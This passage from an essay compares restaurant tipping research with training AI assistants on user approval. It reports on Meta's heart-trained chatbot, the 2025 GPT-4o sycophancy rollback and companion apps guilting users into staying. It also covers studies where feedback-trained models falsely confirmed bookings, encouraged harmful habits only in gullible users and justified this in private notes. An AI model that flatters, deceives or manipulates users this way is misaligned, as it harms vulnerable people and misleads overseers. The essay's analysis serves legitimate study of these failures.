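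Candy probably raises tips by two or three percentage points, at least in the United States. Most tipping experiments in real restaurants were done there or in similar countries, according to *Tipping to the top?* (2026).

A gift can also be information. In an experiment that Strohmetz (2016) adapted for teaching, a waitress at a New Jersey country club wrote on some bills that a special seafood dinner was coming up, usually in about a week. A random selection of the 81 parties got the message. Tips averaged 19.9 per cent with the message and 17.0 per cent without it. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the message can't lower tips. The message may have been useful, but it was also an advertisement, and diners rewarded it before they could know whether the seafood was good.

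### Selling more, and when to stop

Because people tip a percentage of the bill, its size affects the tip far more than any gift does. Lynn estimates that bill size explains about 70 per cent of the differences in dollar tips, and calls it twice as powerful as everything else combined. Rodrigue cites a lower estimate of about 50 per cent.

Lynn therefore advises servers to recommend appetizers, wine and desserts, but only on slow shifts. When people are waiting for tables, a server earns more by seating the next party, because main courses cost more than desserts. Suppose a couple with a $50 bill adds $16 of dessert and coffee and stays 25 minutes longer. At 19 per cent, the server gets about $3 more. On a quiet night, the server still benefits unless the couple tips less than about 14 per cent of the new bill. On a busy night, if the next couple would have spent $50 in an hour at that table,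 the 25-minute delay loses the server about $4 in tips.

Selling more also benefits the owner, because it brings in revenue. It benefits the diners only if they wanted the dessert. A larger tip isn't evidence that they did, because tips rise automatically with the bill.

### Giving away the owner's drinks

A bartender who leaves a drink off the bill pleases the customer at the owner's expense. Michael Brady, Clay Voorhees and Michael Brusco call giving customers unauthorised free or discounted goods and services "sweethearting". For *Service Sweethearting* (2012), they surveyed 171 service employees and 610 of their customers. About two thirds of the employees admitted to sweethearting, and the true share may be higher because people may be reluctant to admit to a form of theft.

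Sweethearting raised the companies' scores for satisfaction, loyalty and recommendations by as much as 9 per cent. But the whole increase came from customers' satisfaction with the employee who gave them free things, and the company could lose that goodwill if it dismissed the employee for stealing.

The owner therefore loses money on the drinks and is also misled if he trusts a survey that makes a dishonest bartender look excellent. This weakens Lynn's advice to judge servers by customer surveys instead of tips, because both measures depend on the person who got the free drink. A stock count would show the loss, because the bottles empty faster than recorded sales can explain.

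### Three predictions for assistants

The research on candy suggests that assistants trained on user approval will add things users didn't ask for, which in a chat mostly means longer answers. Users may also see length as a sign of effort. Rodrigue cites research in which tips were more closely related to the quantity of service, such as the number of trips to the table, than to its quality.

Servers can increase their tips by selling extra items, which suggests that assistants will end their answers with offers and questions that prolong the conversation. This is the least secure of the predictions because tips usually rise with the bill, but approval ratings may not rise with the length of a conversation. If the developer scores each answer separately, a longer conversation does not by itself increase the reward, and closing offers will spread only if users like them. If the developer rewards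 the number of messages or the time people spend in the app, each additional turn increases the reward, much as selling a dessert increases the tip.

Sweethearting suggests that assistants will make concessions that please the user and cost the developer or a third party something.

### Whether people reward length

A preference for long answers was one of the first known side effects of training on human judgements. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts that researchers in 2023 found that reward models scored longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. Others responded in 2024 with a statistical correction for length. Another group argued that people prefer longer answers mainly because they contain more information, in which case some of the preference is reasonable.

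Longer answers still tend to get more approval in some recent comparisons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairs of answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. The preferred answers also tended to be worse on the qualities that matter most for safety. The link with length is a correlation, and the longer answers may have won for some other reason, such as a more confident tone.

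People do not always want more text, though. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compared GPT-4o's and people's choices between long-form answers. They disagreed in 419 cases, and in 248 of these (59 per cent) GPT-4o picked a long answer where people had preferred a concise one. A developer who replaces human raters with a model to save money could therefore get longer answers than people want.

Some newer reward models show the opposite tendency. For *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers made solutions to school mathematics problems two to three times longer without changing the answer, then measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one.

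| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution was concise | Accuracy when the correct solution was verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest kind of model in the table, did well only when the correct solution was the long one, because it was choosing by length. When the researchers cancelled out its response to length, its accuracy fell to about 46 per cent in both columns, slightly worse than chance. The other four models did better with concise solutions, which suggests that a reward model doesn't have to favour length. This bias may be easier to avoid in mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong, than in advice about a job or an illness.

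Training on approval can make answers longer, but how much longer depends on who or what judges them and on whether the developer corrects for length.

### Telling a useful extra from padding

An assistant that cut everything the user didn't ask for would be worse, and sometimes dangerous. If someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee, the most important part of the answer is an unrequested warning that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. A paragraph on how ibuprofen was discovered would also be unrequested, but the user would lose nothing without it.

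Leaving out the warning may lead the user to take a harmful dose, while leaving out the history only saves the user a little time. An evaluator can check whether part of an answer matters by removing it and asking a pharmacist, or another outside rater who knows the subject, whether the remaining advice is still safe and complete. Asking the user works less well, because the history may be pleasant to read and the warning is bad news for somebody with a sore knee.

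*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a similar idea to study five language models that grade answers. In one test, each model compared an answer with a padded version of it. In the other, it compared a complete answer with one that had been cut short. A judge that goes by length alone would choose the longer answer in both tests, while a good judge would choose it only in the second, where the extra text is useful.

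Three of the judges, including a Llama model, favoured the padded version, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. They also picked the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, so they detected missing content but rewarded text that added nothing. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded version, at −0.12, and picked the complete answer 96 per cent of the time. Running the same two tests with ordinary users as judges would show whether people reward both warnings and padding.

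In *Preferred, Not Safer*, longer and more complicated cases led to many more inaccurate and harmful answers, but the models rarely became more cautious, for example by telling the patient to seek urgent care. A developer who simply penalises long answers might therefore remove the few warnings along with the padding.

### Offers and goodbyes that prolong the conversation

*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a trial of a shopping assistant with real customers. Conversations were longer with the version that asked for more context before recommending products. Purchases also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

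The new version did better on the developers' chosen measure of success, the number of exchanges. The extra questions may have helped shoppers choose better products while buying the same number, or they may not have helped at all. The number of purchases doesn't show which happened, since a customer can buy the wrong coat. The share of products that shoppers later returned would be a better measure of whether the questions helped.

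Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are a more troubling example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In more than a third of the farewells collected, the chatbot tried to delay the user, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

The researchers then used such replies in controlled conversations and tested four reasons why people might stay: curiosity, guilt, anger and enjoyment. The replies increased activity after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not. Some people stayed to find out what the chatbot was hinting at, and others stayed to object.

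Those results show a difference between approval and engagement, which developers can easily confuse. A user who sends five angry messages after saying goodbye counts as a success if developers measure messages per conversation, but that user would be unlikely to press a heart. Training on approval might therefore discourage this tactic, while training on engagement would encourage it. The experiment does not show how the companions learned the tactic. Their developers may have trained or instructed them to keep people talking, or the underlying models may have picked it up from human writing.

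Real chat logs are consistent with this but can't show cause. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The comparison accounted for how far into the conversation each message came. But a user who is already absorbed is more likely both to flirt and to keep chatting, so the romantic message may be a sign of a long conversation rather than its cause.

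None of these three studies compared how many closing offers an assistant made before and after it was trained on approval. Researchers could test this fairly simply by training two copies of one model, rewarding one for thumbs-ups and the other for the number of messages. If only the second learned to end every answer with "Would you like me to...?", the habit would be more like selling desserts to increase the bill than giving away chocolates.

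A closing question can still be good service. The user's answer to "Do you take any other medicines?" may change the advice, though the assistant should ask before giving a dose. An offer to turn a two-line answer into a table mostly adds another turn to the conversation.

### Concessions at someone else's expense

The evidence for the third prediction is mostly indirect. An assistant that refuses a request is like a server who charges for a drink instead of giving it away, and the Meta model that predicts hearts gave low scores even to proper refusals. If those scores guide training, the assistant learns to avoid refusing.

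A reply that pleases the user may harm someone outside the conversation. In Cheng and colleagues' quarrel experiments, participants rated a reply more highly when it took their side, and were then less willing to make amends. The friend or relative who didn't get an apology could not rate the reply. Similarly, a student may be pleased with an assistant that writes their essay, but the teacher then marks work the student didn't do.

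Neither example shows that approval training makes an assistant more generous with other people's property. A direct test would give a customer-service assistant the power to issue refunds, train it on customers' ratings, and compare the refunds it grants outside the company's rules before and after the training. The refunds would be measured from the company's accounts, as the free drinks are from the bottles in the bar. Customers' ratings wouldn't work as the measure, because customers would probably give the assistant a high rating for a refund they weren't owed.

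## Assistants trained directly on users' reactions

Meta has come closest to training an assistant on something like tips. Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, on the hearts its users gave it, and then tested it on the public. Users leave a heart by long-pressing a message, which is as optional as giving a thumbs-up in ChatGPT.

People gave the hearts mostly when they were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, often on the last friendly message before they left.

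### Training a model to predict hearts

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of a conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label for whether the answer got a heart. Only about one message in a thousand had received a heart, so a model trained on ordinary conversations could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by never predicting one. The researchers therefore raised the share of answers with hearts to 10 per cent in the training examples. All other answers counted as failures, including those that pleased users who never press hearts.

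The reward model learned to predict hearts well. It scored an answer with a heart above one without about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also had it score ten other versions of the chatbot, and the average scores correlated at .95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. That is far above any correlation between tips and service, but it measures how well the model predicted approval, not how good the answers were. The model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

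It gave some proper refusals low scores because someone who asks for help with something dangerous and is refused is unlikely to press a heart. The examples recorded only whether the user pressed a heart, so a proper refusal had the same label as a useless answer. The researchers tried to filter out the misleading examples with a safety classifier, but this barely helped. Removing harmful answers that got hearts may not be enough, because the good refusals still have none. In the end, they left the flaw in place and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

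### Three weights and a live test

The chatbot was trained with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The first two were based on paid annotators' judgements. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the training favoured the one that scored best. This kind of selection raises warmth faster than quality if approval is more closely related to warmth than to quality.

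Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
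| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 28 per cent with the heavier weight, far too much to be luck. The 9.7 per cent rise with the lighter weight is less certain. The researchers calculated that the true rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 19 per cent, but they treated every prompt as if it came from a different person. Because one user can send many prompts, the real range is wider and may include no gain.

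Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4 per cent with the lighter weight and 16 per cent with the heavier one. Those percentages mean little, because these scores have no natural zero and only the differences between them matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.25-point gap at the heavier weight means that annotators would prefer the answer from the version trained without hearts about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent at the lighter weight. These are predictions of annotators' preferences, so they don't directly show whether users got worse results.

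The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks. When a user thanked it, the version trained without hearts wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a version trained on hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity".

### The case for hearts

The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Giving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of returning, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-ups, after adjusting for how much people had used the chatbot. Love and helpfulness scores were also generally positively correlated, and the lighter weight reduced helpfulness only slightly.

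The link between hearts and returning users is weaker support for the signal than it looks. People who already like a chatbot will both press hearts and come back, whatever the hearts do to its training. The heavier weight also raised the heart rate by only 0.028 percentage points, so even if hearts did cause people to return, the odds of returning would rise by only about 0.02 per cent. However, the few who press hearts may represent many who don't, and a small rise in hearts could then reflect a larger rise in satisfaction. Counting how many users of each version came back would help to settle this, and the researchers name retention as a signal to explore in future.

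Helpfulness fell, even though it correlates with love, because all three versions were being trained to be helpful and the weight on hearts diverted some of that training. The fall is relative to a version trained more on helpfulness, so it doesn't show that training on hearts alone would make answers worse than no training at all.

The claim that the lighter weight did little harm holds for helpfulness but less clearly for safety. Unsafe answers rose by 1.4 points with the lighter weight, about as much as with the heavier one.

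### Which predictions came true

The warm tone is the clearest match with what tipping research predicts. Training on heart reactions made the chatbot noticeably warmer but somewhat less helpful. The rise in unsafe answers fits the prediction that the chatbot would please users at someone else's expense, but only loosely, because the share of harmless requests it refused barely changed. The researchers didn't measure whether the chatbot agreed with users or repeated their requests back to them.

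Tipping research on candy suggested that answers would get longer, but their average length changed by only 1 or 2 per cent. This was not a fair test, because the researchers had already made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores.

The prediction about closing offers was wrong. Servers sell desserts to make the bill larger, which suggested that assistants would prolong conversations with questions such as "How can I help you further?" Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many of these questions as the version trained without them, and tended to end the conversation instead. One answered a user's greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." The version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

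Tipping research gave no reason to expect those goodbyes. A diner tips once, at the end, so a server gains nothing by saying goodbye early in the meal. Servers may hurry a table along on a busy night, but only to seat the next one. A chatbot's user can leave a heart on any message, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Those users were probably pleased with the conversation that was ending, but the reward model rewarded the farewell itself, so the chatbot learned to produce farewells.

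If the extra "bye" messages got hearts at twice the average rate, they would explain only about 2 points of the 28 per cent rise. Other ways of closing a conversation may have contributed, but most of the gain probably came from the tone. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should still let the assistant say goodbye when the user expects it.

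### Other ways of learning from users

Meta relied less on reactions in a separate project that began in January 2024. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so the researchers used annotators' preferences as the main reward. They ended up using only two of the user signals, thumbs-ups and continued conversation, and only to select training examples.

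Using annotators' preferences did not solve the problem of optimising a reward too hard. For the twelfth version, the reward models scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7 per cent on internal ones. In the live test, use fell by 2.9 per cent among people who used the characters, and emoji became more common. Nie and colleagues now treat any such rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

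*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes training models on what users write after an answer. A model can learn what was wrong with an answer from a reply such as "shorter, please", but not from the absence of a heart reaction. The method also uses each person's long-term conversation history, and it beat strong alternatives when the researchers measured results for individual users. But a longer history also gives a model more information for telling users apart, so it may learn that different people reward different things.

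### Servers who sort their customers

Servers have long sorted customers by the tip they expect. *Restaurant service linked to customer demographics, race, research finds* (2013) describes a survey by Zachary Brewster, a sociologist at Wayne State University, who asked 200 servers in 18 restaurants how they thought 18 kinds of table would tip. Servers who expected larger differences in tipping between groups were more likely to report giving excellent service when they expected an excellent tip.

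Black diners are particularly at risk of getting worse service. The Conversation's *What's behind racial differences in restaurant tipping?* describes a national survey of about 1,000 servers, in which 34 per cent thought Black customers were "very bad" tippers and another 36 per cent thought they were below average. KCUR's *Good Service Is A Coin Toss For Those 'Dining While Black'* (2018) reports that 53 per cent admitted not giving Black diners their best service.

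Studies find that Black customers tip less on average, even after allowing for income and their ratings of the service. About half the difference comes from beliefs about what tip is customary. Roughly 70 per cent of white people name 15 to 20 per cent, compared with only 35 per cent of Black people. Brewster puts the difference in tips at "cents, not dollars" after accounting for other factors.

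The expected tip may not be the main cause of the worse service, though. In an experiment described in *Why waiters give Black customers poor service* (Brewster, 2020), Brewster and Gerald Nowak had more than 700 servers and bartenders read about a table of either Black or white customers. Only those who were prejudiced themselves or worked where racist remarks were common said they would give the Black table worse service. In *Restaurant Tipping and Discrimination*, 349 servers expected tips about 11 per cent lower from a Black party of eight than from a white one, but said they would treat the two parties almost identically, whether the tip was voluntary or automatic.

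All of this evidence comes from what servers say they do or would do, and few people like to admit to discrimination. There is fairly good evidence that many servers sort their customers, but weaker evidence that tips alone make them do it.

Training on approval could lead an assistant to sort users even without any prejudice in the workplace, because the model can learn from the reactions themselves which users reward what. But the sorting need not favour the same people as tipping does. Servers have limited time, so they give more of it to good tippers. An assistant can give every user its full attention and still vary its manner. The prediction is that it will treat users differently according to how easily they give approval, and that those who reward flattery or bad advice will get more of it.

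### A model that singled out gullible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the model on both. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

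In the first experiments, all the simulated users could be won over by harmful means. The model learned to do so within a few rounds, in four settings:

- In therapy-like chats, it encouraged users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent.
- When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through.
- When users were unsure about a risky choice, such as whether to start smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
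- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the user held.

Those results are not very surprising, because the users rewarded the harm. In a more realistic experiment with the therapy chats, the researchers made only some of the users gullible and had the rest reward good advice. Background notes on each user described the gullible ones as dependent or easily convinced and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent were gullible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It did the same in a variant where the notes did not call the users gullible.

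A simple calculation shows why so few people are enough. Suppose good advice pleases 60 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of gullible ones, while encouragement pleases 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of gullible ones.

| What the model does | Overall approval, if 2% of users are gullible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 59.2% |
| Encourages only the gullible users | 60.6% |

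If the model had to treat everyone alike, good advice would earn much more approval than bad advice. Once it can tell the two groups apart, it can give bad advice to the gullible group without losing approval from the others. This raises average approval by only 1.4 points, so a developer watching that average would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy chats, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could have led a developer to think the problem was gone.

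They then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one that used the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was best everywhere, and in some settings the model still learned harmful habits from borderline conversations that had passed the screen. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. That is arguably worse, because travellers given a false confirmation will eventually discover they have no ticket, while those talked out of booking may never suspect that the booking system had failed.

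Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. With 2 per cent of users gullible, the trained model scored about the same as the original because the tests did not include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

When the researchers had a trained model write private notes before replying, the model almost always used them to justify harmful advice as good for the user, so its written reasoning was not a reliable warning either.

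### How much this shows about real users

These results are hard to apply directly because the users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, the booking tool always failed, and the background notes clearly indicated which users were gullible. Williams and colleagues present the work as evidence that such behaviour can emerge, and do not claim to show how often it does. The main model was small and is now old, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

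In Meta's live test with real people, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. This is a hint, but it compares kinds of conversation, so it can't show whether the chatbot treated some people worse than others. To find out, a researcher could send the same question to all three versions of the chatbot after different conversation histories, some with users who had readily praised it and others with users who had challenged it. If the answers differed more between histories in the versions trained on hearts, approval training would be the likely cause.

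Later studies have looked at finished models. Jain and colleagues found that students' demographics made no significant difference to how closely models' explanations of policies matched the students' views. The study had only 38 students, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants and gave them a hidden instruction to promote the option they would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund every time without the instruction, but when given it, recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as the reason.

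Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. The other model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most about 2 per cent of replies. To check that the models were responding to the weakness itself, the researchers paired each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." In the nine open-source models, the instruction increased the use of the customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't, and the difference for distress was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little fared slightly better than those who claimed some knowledge.

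This behaviour shows that recent models can take advantage of a customer's weakness without any special training on gullible users. A business's instruction caused it, however, so it is not evidence that approval training would cause it too. In the simulated therapy chats, the model had to learn through training both to recognize gullible users and to treat them differently. A current model can already do much of that, so approval training might only need to reward it.

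## Adding and removing the reward: ChatGPT in 2025 and restaurants without tips

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew the updated model within days because it flattered people. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the cause is harder to identify than in Meta's case, where only the weight on hearts varied. Some restaurants have made the opposite change and stopped taking tips, and researchers have tracked their ratings.

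### What OpenAI changed

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI, it combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. To make use of feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new model praised ideas whatever their merit. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI was more worried that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

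Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### How several small changes could tip the balance

OpenAI believes the April changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the main reward has a share w of the total weight and thumbs have the rest, the candid answer's overall lead is

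w × 1 − (1 − w) × 2 = 3w − 2

Now let each of three changes cost the main reward a tenth of the total weight.

| Weight on the main reward | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (before the changes) | +0.7 |
| 0.8 (one change) | +0.4 |
| 0.7 (two changes) | +0.1 |
| 0.6 (all three) | −0.2 |

The candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer scores higher, and training then favours it. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, and memory and fresher data would have to affect the scores less directly than they do in this example. Still, the example shows why testing the changes separately was not enough.

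### Why the checks missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, has experienced staff talk to the model, and tries it on a small number of users. The April update generally did well on the automated tests, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

A version that staff called HH performed best in the user trial. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. The model had just been trained to earn thumbs-ups, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. Restaurant managers would make the same mistake if they paid servers in tips and then used the average tip to check whether tipping improves service.

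The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tested HH by hand and thought it was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. These testers were somewhat like outside raters because they were not relying on the model for help. OpenAI relied on the figures from users over the testers' impressions. It now describes that decision as "the wrong call" and has promised to block launches over personality or reliability problems even when user trials look good.

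Trial users liked a model that the public mocked within hours. The loudest critics may have been unlike the average user. People may also enjoy one flattering answer but be tired of flattery by the twentieth. This second explanation would fit OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

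Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not be enough if the measure is whether people return. HH also did well on how many people came back daily. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but even then, frequent use is a poor sign that the help is working.

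### Whether the thumbs were to blame

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Meta's experiment with hearts suggests a similar problem.

OpenAI is more cautious in its published account. It says user feedback likely amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence that memory does so broadly.

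The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, is a further reason for caution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG dated from late March, before OpenAI added the thumbs reward, so that reward can't explain all the flattery. But users had some influence on GG too. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, though it didn't explain how it had used the data before April.

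OpenAI could separate the causes by training the April model again without the thumbs reward, then training another version with that reward as the only change. It doesn't report such a comparison in either of its accounts. The thumbs reward probably contributed a good deal, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it alone.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases from that period of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases show why sycophancy matters, but they also don't establish which part of the training, if any, was responsible.

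### A less sycophantic successor

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. This time OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy during training and used the grades as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones.

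A model trained to satisfy a sycophancy grader ought to do well on a similar test, so OpenAI's figures need an independent check. Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, ran one. It had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations about personal matters, each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 side by side and unlabelled. The evaluators flagged sycophancy as a problem in 9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2 per cent of GPT-5's, a fall of nearly 80 per cent, which is close to OpenAI's own figures. The evaluators were also the users, so they could report only the sycophancy they recognized.

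The same evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but with 850 conversations, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. It is safer to conclude that removing most of the noticeable sycophancy did not raise approval of GPT-5 and may have lowered it slightly.

### The protests and the return of warmth

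Many users were much more upset than the blind comparison would suggest. OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, and Platformer describes a large backlash. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. Free Press Journal reports that about a third called the chatbot more than a tool, and 22 per cent described it as a companion.

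Surge AI's evaluators talked to two unlabelled models for a single conversation, while the protesters had lost a model they knew. People who post about losing a chatbot are also a small, self-selected group, much like people who press hearts.

OpenAI gave way, first restoring GPT-4o for paying users and then making GPT-5 friendlier with phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". In its announcement, which a user copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said sycophancy had not risen in internal tests, but it gave no figures. The claim is plausible, because an assistant can say "Good question" and still correct the user, but the phrase may be a way of seeking approval, much as a server seeks tips.

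In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. By then customers could choose among personalities such as "friendly" and "candid".

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day and newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since most people use the free version of ChatGPT and could not choose it. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*), and some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT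 on 13 February. On 11 March it also removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models that OpenAI says were shaped by feedback from GPT-4o's admirers (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

### How developers use feedback in 2026

OpenAI continued to learn from users after April 2025. GPT-5 introduced a router, a program that decides which model answers each message. Its training signals include users' preferences and their switches between models, as well as measured correctness. In December 2025, Altman urged staff to make "better use of user signals" and to aim for the top of LM Arena, according to Tangermann's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a leaderboard whose voters tended to prefer answers that agreed with people who were wrong about morals or relationships.

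OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, describes a more promising use of user feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors and turned them into a test for new models. A separate model with web access checks the new answers, so users' complaints only decide which questions go into the test. On these conversations, the larger of the two updated models made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than its predecessor. Testing on questions that older models failed tends to favour a new model, but the improvement was about the same on two sets of questions chosen in other ways.

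This approach resembles a restaurant that inspects its kitchen after reading complaints. It avoids rewarding flattery, but it misses errors that users don't notice, including ones that pleased them.

The August report also includes tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations. Its safety chapter has no separate sycophancy score to compare with the earlier scores of 0.145 and 0.052. None of these documents gives the current weight on thumbs-ups.

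Less is known about other developers, except that Meta relies on annotators for its AI characters. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy as early as 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but this does not show how much users' ratings count in its training.

### Restaurants that stopped taking tips

A restaurant can eliminate tips by raising menu prices to cover service or by adding a fixed charge to the bill. This was a popular idea in the mid-2010s. An American Express survey of 503 American restaurants found that 18 per cent had already done one or the other, and another 29 per cent expected to.

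Danny Meyer, whose Union Square Hospitality Group runs restaurants in New York, made the best-known attempt to end tipping. In October 2015 he announced that 13 of the restaurants would raise wages and stop taking tips (Fortune, 2015). He had nearly done so in the 1990s, but servers preferred to keep their tips, which amounted to a commission. He restored tips in July 2020 (Thorn, 2020).

Meyer's reversal is weak evidence about service. He cited the strain of the pandemic and wrote that the problem was "the inability to share tips", not tips themselves (letter quoted by CTV News). In New York, only dining-room staff could receive tips, so Meyer promised kitchen staff a share of revenue instead (Restaurant Dive).

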